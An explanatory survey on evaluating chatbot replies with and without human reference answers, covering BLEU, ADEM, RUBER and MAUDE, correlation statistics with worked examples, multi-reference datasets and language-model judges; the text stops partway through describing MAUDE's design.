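# Scoring dialogue systems with and without human reference answers: cost, behaviour on new data, and trade-offs

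## What dialogue metrics measure and what they need from people

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Each time its developers change something, they need to know whether the replies got better or worse. The most reliable way to find out is to have people rate the replies. But human evaluation is expensive and slow, and repeating it often gives a different result, according to *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022). Researchers therefore also use automatic metrics, which are programs that give a reply a score meant to approximate a person's rating.

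Referenced metrics compare the chatbot's reply with one that a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. Unreferenced metrics score the reply from the conversation alone; many papers, including *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), call them reference-free. Referenced metrics can't score a chatbot while it is talking with someone live, because nobody has written a reply to compare with. Some researchers also think that whether a metric uses references determines how well it works on conversations unlike those it was built on, though this is less obvious.

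### Context, reply, reference and rating

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) give an example in which one speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests seeing a movie. These two turns are the context, which means everything said before the reply being scored. The chatbot replies, "Nah, let's do something active." The reference reply is a person's response to the same context, "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" The reference is usually the next turn in the original conversation between two people.

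A human rating is a number, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, that someone gives the chatbot's reply after reading it in context. A reference answer is instead an alternative reply, with no judgment of the chatbot's.

The two replies in the example share no words, but both are sensible. Whether a reply is sensible depends on the context. Lowe and colleagues point out that if the question had been whether the other person had heard of any good movies recently, the reference would still fit but the chatbot's reply would not.

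### Two jobs for people

*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (Farea, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate question-answering programs, uses the phrase "human reference scores", which conflates two tasks: writing reference replies and rating replies. A referenced metric needs a reference reply for every context in which it scores. Some metrics need human ratings for training, and all metrics need them so that researchers can check the metrics' quality.

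ADEM, the metric that Lowe and colleagues built, needs both reference replies and human scores. Each of the 4,104 entries in its dataset contains a context, a candidate reply, a reference reply and a human score. Lowe and colleagues used the scores to train ADEM to predict the rating a person would give. Once trained, ADEM can score a reply that nobody has rated, but it still needs a reference reply because the reference is one of the inputs to its formula.

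Every metric has to be checked against human ratings. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, observe that these ratings cost so much that researchers almost always collect them only for this purpose. Language-model judges, which are large language models prompted to rate a reply or a whole conversation, need the same check. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of chatbots that operate software tools, compares its judge with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for whether the chatbot completed its task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached correlations with human annotations of only 0.34 and 0.35 on two of the qualities it rated.

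That last check used 50 annotated samples, whereas ADEM relies on thousands of human ratings. The human ratings a metric needs can therefore be a small set collected once or a large set that may have to be collected again for each new kind of conversation.

### Two ways to sort metrics

Dialogue metrics differ in whether they need a reference answer and whether they are learned, meaning that their parameters were fitted to data. That data may be replies with human ratings or conversations without ratings. All four combinations exist, and the table gives one metric for each.

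| Metric | Reference reply at each scoring | Fitted to | Use of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | Nothing | Checking only |
| ADEM | Yes | Human ratings of replies on Twitter | Training and checking |
| MAUDE | No | Conversations without ratings | Checking only |
| FED | No | Nothing | Checking only |

BLEU counts the word sequences that a reply shares with the reference. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MAUDE, a network trained to tell real next turns from false ones. FED measures the probability that a language model assigns to certain hand-written follow-up remarks after the reply.

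FED's place in the table is open to dispute, because its language model was trained on many Reddit conversations but not fine-tuned for scoring. Surveys differ on which metrics count as trained. Farea and colleagues include BERTScore, which compares a reply with its reference using a pretrained language model, while Yeh and colleagues list no training data for it. The distinction between human and automatic labels is also less clear for newer metrics. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) presents MTDEval, an unreferenced metric trained on the judgments of several language models, but it still came with 600 human-annotated conversations for evaluation.

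ADEM makes it hard to generalise about referenced metrics because it needs a reference and was also trained on one set of ratings. If it does badly on new data, either property could be the cause. BLEU also needs a reference, but it is not trained on ratings.

### How researchers judge a metric

The usual test of a metric is how well its scores correlate with human ratings of the same replies. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between the scores and the ratings is to a straight line. Spearman's uses ranks, so it measures only how closely the metric and the raters agree on the order of the replies. Both range from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (a perfect positive relationship).

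A crude referenced metric could count how many of a reply's words also occur in the reference about the Turing film. Here are five possible replies to the suggestion of a movie, with invented human ratings.

| Reply | Human rating | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Yeah, that film about Turing looks great. | 5 | 6 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 4 | 0 |
| Yeah, the film about Turing, maybe. | 3 | 5 |
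| The weather looks great. | 2 | 3 |
| I sold the car. | 1 | 1 |

Both columns of numbers have a mean of 3. Measured from that mean, the ratings are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and the word counts are 3, −3, 2, 0, −2. Pearson's correlation multiplies these deviations pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

r = (6 − 3 + 0 + 0 + 4) / √(10 × 26) = 7 / 16.1 = 0.43

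For Spearman's, rank each column from highest to lowest. The ratings rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the word counts 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. The differences are 0, −3, 1, 1, 1, and their squares add up to 12. With n replies and no ties, the formula is one minus six times that sum, divided by n(n² − 1):

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.40

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the reply about doing something active, a good reply that shares no words with the reference. Without it, Spearman's correlation rises to 1 and Pearson's to 0.95, though the metric is just as crude. With so few points, adding or removing one reply can turn a mediocre result into an excellent one.

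### Turns and systems

The calculation above is at turn level, where each point is a single reply. In a system-level correlation, each point is one chatbot. Researchers average the metric's scores over all its replies, then average the human ratings of the same replies. Some datasets also have ratings of whole conversations, which allow a dialogue-level correlation in between. System-level correlation is appealing because developers mostly want to know which chatbot is better, and averaging evens out errors on single replies.

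On 616 test replies, ADEM had a turn-level Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human scores. Lowe and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 0.954, but they calculated it from only four points: three programs and a set of replies written by people. That is too few to show that ADEM is near-perfect at system level.

With exactly four points, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely if a metric's averages are unrelated to the human ones and both follow a normal distribution. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance, is then one minus the size of the correlation. The published figures match this. ADEM's correlation of 0.954 has a p-value of 0.046, and the 0.308 of BLEU-2, a version of BLEU that looks at single words and pairs, has one of 0.692. ADEM's p-value falls just below the customary threshold of 0.05, and a correlation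 of 0.94 would have missed it. The result is still some evidence for ADEM, which put the four sources in almost the same order as people did, but it cannot show how ADEM would rank a fifth.

A system-level correlation is even less informative when it compares only two systems, because a straight line always passes through two points. One of the test sets that Yeh and colleagues used has replies from only two chatbots, and every system-level correlation they report for it is +1 or −1. On that set, ADEM has a system-level correlation of +1 and a turn-level Pearson correlation of 0.06, while the metric GRADE has a system-level correlation of −1 and a turn-level correlation of 0.28.

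Small numbers of systems are normal in this field. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied 32 metrics on 30 subsets of rated text, including a dialogue dataset with five systems. They split each subset in half at random, ranked the metrics on each half, and compared the two rankings. The rankings agreed at 0.77 (1 means identical) when they pooled all replies and used Pearson's correlation, but only at 0.49 when they used system-level Spearman correlations. System-level figures may therefore rank the metrics quite differently on another sample of conversations, so turn-level figures deserve more weight, at least with only four or five chatbots.

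### Live conversations and unfamiliar data

Online evaluation means scoring a chatbot while it talks with a person or another chatbot. Sinha and colleagues use the term in this sense and identify the missing reference reply as the obstacle. After a turn or two, the context includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so the conversation is new and no dataset contains a human continuation of it. People can still rate such conversations. Two of the collections that Yeh and colleagues used consist of rated conversations with chatbots, without any references. BLEU and ADEM need a reference, so they could not be tested on these collections, but the ratings could still be used to check the unreferenced metrics.

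Out-of-distribution data are data unlike those a metric was fitted to. They can differ in at least four ways:

- Another subject. A metric fitted to small talk about daily life may have to score technical help with a computer.
- Another reply generator. Weak chatbots make mistakes of grammar that stronger ones do not, so a metric that learned to spot such mistakes may have little to go on when the chatbots improve.
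- Other raters. Mehri and colleagues note that people's ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and that research groups use different names and instructions for what seems to be the same quality.
- Altered text. Someone shuffles, drops or repeats the words of a reply to see whether its score falls. Sinha and colleagues ran all three tests on MAUDE, but they had also used all three kinds of damage in its training, so for MAUDE this was familiar material.

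BLEU has no training data, so strictly speaking, no data is new to it. It can still perform poorly on some conversations, but for other reasons.

### The claim in three parts

The argument against referenced metrics appears in compact form in the survey by Farea and colleagues, in the paragraph that introduces MAUDE. First, they write that producing human reference scores is "practically impossible" in online evaluation, which rules out ADEM there. Second, referenced metrics of this type "behave poorly on out-of-distribution data". Third, unreferenced metrics "can easily overcome these challenges" while staying competitive with referenced ones. (ACM Computing Surveys published a revised version, *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2025), with a new classification of metrics; the wording here is from 2022.)

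Sinha and colleagues, whose metric the paragraph describes, kept the two human tasks separate. They objected to using referenced metrics in live conversation because there is no reference reply, and to using ADEM on new datasets because its training requires many human ratings from each dataset. The survey changes the first objection to one about scores and extends the second from ADEM to referenced metrics of its type.

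A metric that needs no reference answers can be used in live conversation, but it may still have been trained on a narrow range of dialogue. Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE only on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of strangers get to know each other while playing assigned characters.

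## The case for comparing replies with a human reference

Researchers have used reference replies despite their drawbacks, because it is easier to compare a reply with a good answer than to judge it from the conversation alone. Lowe and colleagues make this point about ADEM.

Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves, and the human reference answer is "At 11.40". A metric that uses this reference can mark down a chatbot that replies "At 9.15". Without the reference, a metric can only compare the reply with the question, and both times are plausible answers.

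The best early evidence for references came from machine translation, the task BLEU was designed for. BLEU's designers found a system-level correlation of 0.99 between its scores and human ratings over five translation systems, a figure Lowe and colleagues cite for comparison with their own. Five systems is a small sample, but chance would produce a correlation that strong only about one time in a thousand. It also makes sense that BLEU works for translation, because a sentence has a fairly small set of reasonable translations and many of them share words. A good translation will therefore usually overlap with one of a few references.

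### How BLEU scores a reply

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n words. For each length n it calculates a precision, Pₙ, which is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a reply consisting of the word "the" four times gets 1/4 rather than 4/4 against a reference with a single "the". BLEU-N is the geometric mean of the precisions up to length N, multiplied by a brevity penalty b:

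BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty b is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference. If the reply is shorter, b = exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the reply and r is the number in the reference. Without this penalty, a one-word reply could get full marks if that word appeared in the reference.

In the movie example, the seven-word reference was "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" Here are the BLEU-2 scores for three possible replies, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

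| Reply | P₁ | P₂ | b | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeah, that film about Turing looks great. | 6/7 | 4/6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The weather looks great. | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0.67 | 0 |

BLEU-2 scores an irrelevant remark about the weather above a sensible reply. Some versions of BLEU count punctuation marks as words, which raises the sensible reply's BLEU-1 score from 0 to about 0.11, but only because the reply and the reference both contain a comma.

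The geometric mean causes another problem for short texts, because a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero and few chat replies share a four-word sequence with their reference. Many programs therefore add a small constant to the counts, a technique called smoothing.

### One context, many good replies

The main objection to comparing replies with a reference is that a message can have many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested how much this matters in practice, using casual Twitter conversations and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems on the Ubuntu operating system.

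Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from each collection and gave each one five replies. One was a random message from elsewhere in the data, and one was a new reply by a person. Two were existing messages picked by programs, one by TF-IDF, which matches distinctive words, and the other by the Dual Encoder, a neural network. The fifth came from HRED, a neural network that composes its own sentences. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, then compared the other 23 volunteers' ratings with each metric's scores.

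The table gives Spearman correlations over the 100 replies in each collection. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and ROUGE finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. The next three metrics compare word meanings.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 |
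| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | −0.139 |
| Greedy matching | 0.212 | 0.053 |
| Vector extrema | 0.210 | 0.092 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.948 | 0.955 |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and no metric reached that on Ubuntu. The last row shows that the raters were consistent enough for a metric to match them. Liu and colleagues suggest that good Ubuntu replies contain specific technical words that the chatbots rarely produced, and that there may be more ways to answer such questions.

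Even BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter turned out to be too high. It fell from 0.358 to 0.203 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one in a billion, and BLEU-4's correlation came from the smoothing constant. A year later, Lowe and colleagues noticed that every message in the data began with a speaker marker, which created matching word pairs unrelated to the content. Without the markers, BLEU-2's correlation was 0.065, and none of the BLEU or ROUGE correlations was significant. On the larger dataset they built for ADEM, BLEU-2's correlation was 0.039. BLEU-2 therefore gives almost no information about the quality of a single chat reply when it has only one reference.

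Liu and colleagues expected, but had not tested, that BLEU would do better in constrained tasks, where one part of the program selects the content of a reply and another only puts it into words. Such tasks are closer to translation.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

One response to the objection is to credit words with similar meanings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that usually appear near it, so "film" and "movie" end up close together. The embedding average takes the mean of the vectors in each text and measures the angle between the two means. Greedy matching pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text. Vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each position of the vectors, which gives more weight to unusual words.

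As the table shows, none of this helped much. On Twitter the three metrics reached 0.21 to 0.23, and on Ubuntu they did no better than word overlap. Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone says they have never felt so sad and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The reference offers to listen and adds "youre welcome". A chatbot replied "i'm just so happy for you", which people rated low but all the embedding metrics scored highly, probably because both replies contain "i" and "happy" is close to "welcome".

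Similarity in meaning is also the wrong test for many good replies. Someone invited to see a movie could accept with "the film about Turing looks great" or decline with "Let's do something active". A better similarity metric could recognise a paraphrase of the reference, but these two replies would still differ in meaning.

### Several references for each context

The more direct response is to collect more references, including one from somebody who doesn't want to see a movie. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, did this for the test set of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations in English. Crowd workers wrote four more replies for each of 6,740 contexts, nearly 27,000 in all. Each metric then compared the chatbot's reply with all five references and kept the highest score:

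score(y, R) = max d(y, r) over all references r in R

Here y is the chatbot's reply, R the set of references, and d any measure of similarity. In one conversation, a customer asks for the check and the chatbot replies, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." People rated this reply 5 out of 5 on average, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?" The score rose to 0.33 when more references were added, including "i'll be right back with it".

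Gupta and colleagues collected ratings of 500 replies, five for each of 100 contexts. All 11 metrics they tried correlated better with the ratings when given several references instead of one. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation rose from 0.025 to 0.208, METEOR's from 0.106 to 0.225, and that of vector extrema, the best of them, from 0.192 to 0.279. More references also corrected BLEU-2's ranking of people and chatbots. With a single reference, it scored human replies lower on average than those of three of the four chatbots. With several, human replies had the highest average, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best chatbot.

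Adding references raised correlations sharply up to three to five references, and the gains levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. If so, missing references can't easily explain why the correlations all stayed below 0.3, and the similarity measures must also have been flawed. But crowd workers who write several replies in one sitting may tend to think of the same obvious ones, so that the eighth reference adds little even though many good replies are still missing.

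In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) worked on a larger scale. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, has five new references for each of 19,071 contexts, or about 95,000 replies. Their correlations were also higher. With four references instead of one, BLEU-2's correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.40 and BERTScore's from 0.29 to 0.39. But these correlations measure something easier than agreement with ratings. People wrote all the replies, half for the context in question and half for some other conversation, and the metric only had to tell the two groups apart. BLEU-2 was right 69% of the time with several references and 58% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. A metric can do fairly well at this by detecting whether a reply is on topic, which doesn't help rank two chatbots that both stay on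 topic.

Language models have since made references much cheaper. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 requests that people had put to two chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena before choosing the better answer. Several language models then wrote reference answers to the same requests. With five of these references, BLEU picked the answer that the person preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 65.1% of the time. Two reward models, which are large networks that other researchers had trained on human preferences and which need no reference, reached 76.7% and 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the stronger one.)

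In this test, the quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72%, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which was worse than picking the longer answer. Averaging BLEU with a reward model also beat either one alone, so the reference added information that the reward model's score lacked.

This result does not reverse those from 2016, but it does show that BLEU's weakness depends on the kind of conversation and on the references, and that BLEU is a much better metric where good answers resemble each other. Many of the requests on Chatbot Arena ask for facts or for a particular format, which leaves fewer good ways to respond than when a friend suggests a movie. In one example that Chang and colleagues discuss, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, and BLEU rewarded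 the answer that had the right figure, 6.1 billion, and headings for both languages.

### Choosing better references

Some references are less useful than others. If a reference is "I don't know", any chatbot that gives the same empty answer will get full marks. To address this, *deltaBLEU* (2015) introduced a version of BLEU that weights references by human ratings, adding credit for overlap with good references and subtracting it for overlap with bad ones. The paper acknowledges that rating the references has an upfront cost, after which developers need less human evaluation.

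According to *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021), deltaBLEU reached a Spearman correlation of 0.485 over groups of 100 replies, against 0.26 for BLEU with one reference. For single replies it stayed below 0.1. Averaging over a hundred replies removes a lot of noise, so a metric can be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot and still be useless for finding the bad replies in a conversation. Sai and colleagues also tried deltaBLEU on their easier task, where it reached 0.29, below BLEU-2's 0.40. However, they weighted every relevant reference 1 and every irrelevant one −1, so this didn't test detailed human weights.

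Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*, tried to do without ratings of the references by predicting how reliable a set of references would be. They collected 5,000 messages from Chinese social media. Each message had up to 200 replies that could serve as references, and 14 chatbot replies that five people had rated. They defined the reliability of a set of references for a message as the correlation, across the 14 chatbot replies, between the human ratings and the scores a metric gave using that set.

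REAM# uses a neural network to predict a reference set's reliability from the message and the references alone. The network was also trained to predict lower reliability for a damaged set, with a good reference removed or a reply to another message inserted, than for the intact set. To build a better set, REAM# adds candidate references one at a time and keeps those that raise the predicted reliability, without weighting them.

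Using ten selected references instead of one raised the Pearson correlation of BERTScore from 0.288 to 0.389. For a version of BLEU that compares the reply with each reference separately and keeps the best score, it rose from 0.246 to 0.331. The ordinary multi-reference version of BLEU didn't improve with more good references. This conflicts with what Sai and colleagues found for BLEU's standard formula, though their task was different.

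It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from selecting the references. Gao and colleagues found that correlations rose steadily as the program added references it had selected, and erratically when it added random ones. But they also report that, with ten random references to each of the same 500 test messages, BERTScore averaged 0.404 and the modified BLEU 0.402, both higher than with the ten selected ones. Unless they calculated the two sets of figures differently, having more references accounts for the whole gain.

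### How ADEM learns to compare

These methods all use a fixed formula for similarity and improve its inputs. Lowe and colleagues instead fitted the formula to human ratings in their metric, ADEM. They also gave it the dialogue context, which BLEU ignores. ADEM works in four steps.

First, an encoder made of two recurrent neural networks turns text into vectors. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. The lower network reads the words of a turn and produces one vector for it. The upper network reads those vectors in order, and its final state is a vector that represents the conversation so far. The encoder produces such a vector for the context (**c**), the reference (**r**) and the chatbot's reply (**r̂**).

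Because ratings are scarce, the encoder has to be trained before they are used. Lowe and colleagues trained it as part of a chatbot that predicts the next turn of Twitter conversations, which requires only the conversations. They then compressed its vectors from 2,000 numbers to 50 and left the encoder unchanged after that.

Next comes the score:

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

M and N are matrices, or tables of numbers, of size 50 by 50. The first term measures how well the reply fits the context and the second how well it matches the reference, while the constants α and β bring the result into the range 1 to 5. Before training, M and N are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so each term multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the products. Training changes M and N to give more weight to the positions, and combinations of positions, that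 matter to human raters.

Finally, training adjusts M and N to minimise the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ones, added up over all the rated replies:

L = Σ (score − human rating)² + γ‖θ‖²

The last term, in which θ stands for all the numbers in M and N, penalises large values. Without it, ADEM could fit the quirks of individual ratings, because the two matrices contain 5,000 numbers and the training set has only 2,872 ratings, which crowd workers gave to replies on Twitter. Squaring the differences makes large errors count disproportionately, which pushes ADEM towards scores near the average.

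ADEM adds a context term and a reference term, so a reply can earn a high score from either one. For example, if the context vector is **c** = (2, 0), the reference vector is **r** = (0, 2), and M and N are identity matrices, a reply at (1.5, 0) gets 3 from the context and 0 from the reference. A reply at (0, 1.5) gets 0 and 3, which is the same total. ADEM can therefore reward "Nah, let's do something active", which fits the question but doesn't resemble the reference.

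The context and the reference never interact in ADEM's formula, so resembling a given reference adds the same amount to the score in every conversation. ADEM can lower the context term when a reply doesn't fit the conversation, but it can't change how much the reference term counts.

### ADEM's results on Twitter

On the 616 test replies, whose contexts did not appear in the training data, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 with human scores, compared with 0.051 for BLEU-2 and 0.096 for ROUGE. ADEM's system-level correlation of 0.954 adds little evidence because it is based on only four data points.

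BLEU-2 and ADEM both had the reference, so it can't explain why BLEU-2's correlation was 0.051 and ADEM's was 0.428. Some of the gap comes from the context and much of it from the ratings. With M and N still at their starting values, the correlation was −0.091, so the encoder's vectors were no use for scoring until M and N had been trained on the ratings. ADEM also did better with more ratings. In a separate series of runs, it reached 0.414 with all the training ratings, 0.400 with half of them, 0.245 with a tenth and 0.098 with a twentieth.

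Lowe and colleagues also looked at replies on which word overlap fails. People gave 237 of the test replies a 4 or a 5. When the metrics were rescaled to the same range, BLEU-2 and ROUGE both scored 146 of these below 2. ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4. One of the 60 was "because it's brilliant", a reply to someone who had just heard a second recommendation for the same video player. The reference reply described the writer's own equipment at home. But ADEM also scored 42 of the 237 good replies below 2.

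### What the reference added

Lowe and colleagues trained two reduced versions of ADEM to find out where its performance came from. One kept only the context term and the other only the reference term. The table gives each version's Spearman correlations on the test set and on the validation set, a separate set of 616 replies that they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Version | Validation set | Test set |
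|---|---|---|
| Context only | 0.338 | 0.366 |
| Reference only | 0.404 | 0.352 |
| Both | 0.410 | 0.428 |

The context seems slightly more useful than the reference on the test set, but less useful on the validation set. With about 600 replies, a correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so the difference of 0.014 between the two reduced versions on the test set is too small to be meaningful. The table can't show which source of information is better.

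Adding a reference to the context gained 0.072 on the validation set and 0.062 on the test set. Adding the context to the reference had a less consistent effect, gaining only 0.006 on the validation set but 0.076 on the test set. This is early evidence that a reference contains information that a metric can't get from the context, even when the metric has been trained on human ratings. The experiment covers only one collection of Twitter messages and one simple formula.

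The same table also weakens the case that a reference is indispensable. The context-only version of ADEM is an unreferenced metric, and its correlation of 0.366 is 86% of the full version's and about seven times that of BLEU-2, which uses the reference but not the context. Like the full ADEM, RUBER, a metric from 2018, combines a comparison with the reference and a check against the context, but it is trained without human ratings.

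*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) revisits the same question with much stronger evaluators, comparing ways of prompting 11 open-source language models to act as judges. The judges' accuracy averaged 77.7% with RefMatch, a method that gives them a reference answer, compared with 72.3% and 71.2% for two prompts without a reference. Two other prompts with a reference averaged 74.8% and 74.0%, so a good part of the benefit depends on how the prompt tells the judge to use the reference. Pairs of judges also agreed more often with a reference (81.4% of the time) than without one (76.6%). The gains were larger for models that had done poorly without a reference, and having one brought small judges close to the quality of much larger ones.

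## The case for metrics trained to tell real replies from false ones

The context-only version of ADEM showed that a metric can score replies without a reference, but it was trained on thousands of human ratings. Recorded conversations can replace those ratings. Every turn after the first is a reply a person really gave, so it can serve as an example of a good one. Bad replies are easy to make, for instance by copying a turn from a different conversation. A network trained to tell real replies from false ones can then score a chatbot's reply by how real it looks in its context, without human ratings or a reference.

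Suppose a recording contains the suggestion to see a movie, followed by the remark about the Turing film. That pair is a good example. To make a bad one, a program keeps the suggestion and replaces the reply with a turn from elsewhere, such as "Have you tried restarting the printer?" Researchers call the false reply a negative sample. A million recorded exchanges provide a million good examples, and the program can make as many bad ones as needed.

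This training only works if real replies are mostly good and false ones mostly bad, and both seem to be true. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) asked dialogue researchers to rate replies in two collections of conversations. The original human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.36 out of 5, while the chatbots' replies averaged between 2.3 and 3.5. Sai and colleagues had people check 500 randomly chosen replies used as false examples, having already excluded short, all-purpose ones, and found that 95% were irrelevant to their new context.

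The training also helps score empty replies. "I don't know" appears as a real reply in many conversations and as a negative sample in many others, so Mehri and Eskenazi expect a network to score it near 0.5.

### How RUBER works

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first metrics of this kind. The name stands for "Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine", and the two metrics work separately.

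The referenced half compares the chatbot's reply with a reference and involves no training of its own. It works like vector extrema, except that it keeps both the largest and the smallest values in each position.

The unreferenced half compares the reply with the query, the single turn before it. A recurrent network reads each text forwards and backwards and produces a vector **q** for the query and a vector **r** for the reply. A second network takes both vectors and the product **q**ᵀM**r**, where M is a learned matrix like those in ADEM, and outputs a score s between 0 and 1.

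Tao and colleagues trained this half on about 1.45 million samples from Douban, a Chinese online forum. For each query q and its real reply r, the program picked another reply r⁻ at random and adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

Δ is the margin by which the real reply's score should exceed the false reply's score. With a margin of 0.5, the losses for three invented pairs of scores are as follows.

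| Score of the real reply | Score of the false reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row the gap already exceeds the margin, so the network learns nothing more from that pair. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 0.6 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.4. A score of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself.

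RUBER rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, then combines them by taking their minimum, maximum, geometric mean or arithmetic mean. For example, "Nah, let's do something active" might score 0.8 for fitting the query but 0.2 for resembling the reference. The combined score would then be 0.2 using the minimum, 0.4 using the geometric mean, 0.5 using the arithmetic mean and 0.8 using the maximum.

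Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as 0, 1 or 2. One chatbot retrieved existing replies and the other generated its own. Judging by the published p-values, there were about 300 replies from each chatbot. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings.

| Metric | Retrieval chatbot | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.224 | −0.001 |
| Referenced half | 0.284 | 0.343 |
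| Similarity to the query, untrained | 0.225 | 0.381 |
| Unreferenced half | 0.428 | 0.414 |
| Blend: minimum | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| Blend: geometric mean | 0.456 | 0.452 |
| Blend: arithmetic mean | 0.459 | 0.451 |
| Blend: maximum | 0.326 | 0.387 |

The unreferenced half did better than the referenced half on both chatbots, clearly so on the retrieval chatbot. This is good evidence for training on real and false replies. The evidence is weaker for the generative chatbot, where measuring how similar the reply's words were to the query's gave 0.381 without any training, and the network added only 0.033.

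Averaging in the referenced half raised the correlation further, from 0.428 to 0.459 on the retrieval chatbot. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, but the same small gain appeared on the generative chatbot, so the improvement may well be real. Taking the maximum of the two halves was the worst blend because a reply then needs a high score from only one of them.

### When blending makes things worse

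In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019), Ghazarian, Wei and colleagues rebuilt RUBER for English conversations from DailyDialog and got the opposite result on blending. Their main change was to use BERT, a language model from Google that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. They compared twelve versions of the unreferenced half on 300 replies from one chatbot, each rated by three crowd workers.

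RUBER's original design reached a Pearson correlation of 0.28, and the best version reached 0.55. The best version used BERT's vectors, took the largest value in each position across a text's words, and replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy, which treats each pair as a yes-or-no question. Adding a referenced half, also built on BERT, lowered its correlation to 0.49 using the maximum of the two halves' scores, 0.45 using the mean and 0.05 using the minimum. The original design's correlation also fell, from 0.28 to 0.22 at best.

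Ghazarian and colleagues suspect that the difference in data or language is the cause. Weakness in the half of the metric that uses references would also explain the result. Vector extrema agreed only weakly with human ratings on DailyDialog when it had a single reference, and averaging a good score with a poor one can easily make the good one less accurate. If so, the result mostly reflects this way of using references and is little evidence about whether they are worth having.

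The winning version is poor at detecting wrong word order. After Sai and colleagues retrained it on their own data, it classified 93.5% of relevant replies as relevant, and it still classified 80.4% as relevant when their words were reversed. Random negative samples are ordinary sentences, so training with no other negatives doesn't teach a network to reject replies whose words are in the wrong order.

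### MAUDE's design

Sinha and colleagues gave MAUDE the whole context to read instead of one turn, and six kinds of negative sample instead of one.

The encoder is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. It converts each turn into a vector of 768 numbers, which a learned matrix compresses to 300. A recurrent layer then processes the context vectors in both directions, so the score can depend on how the conversation moved between turns. The network takes the largest value in each position across the turns to form a single context vector, **c**. Its last part receives **c** and the reply's vector, **h**, along with their position-by-position products and differences, and produces a score between 0 and 1.

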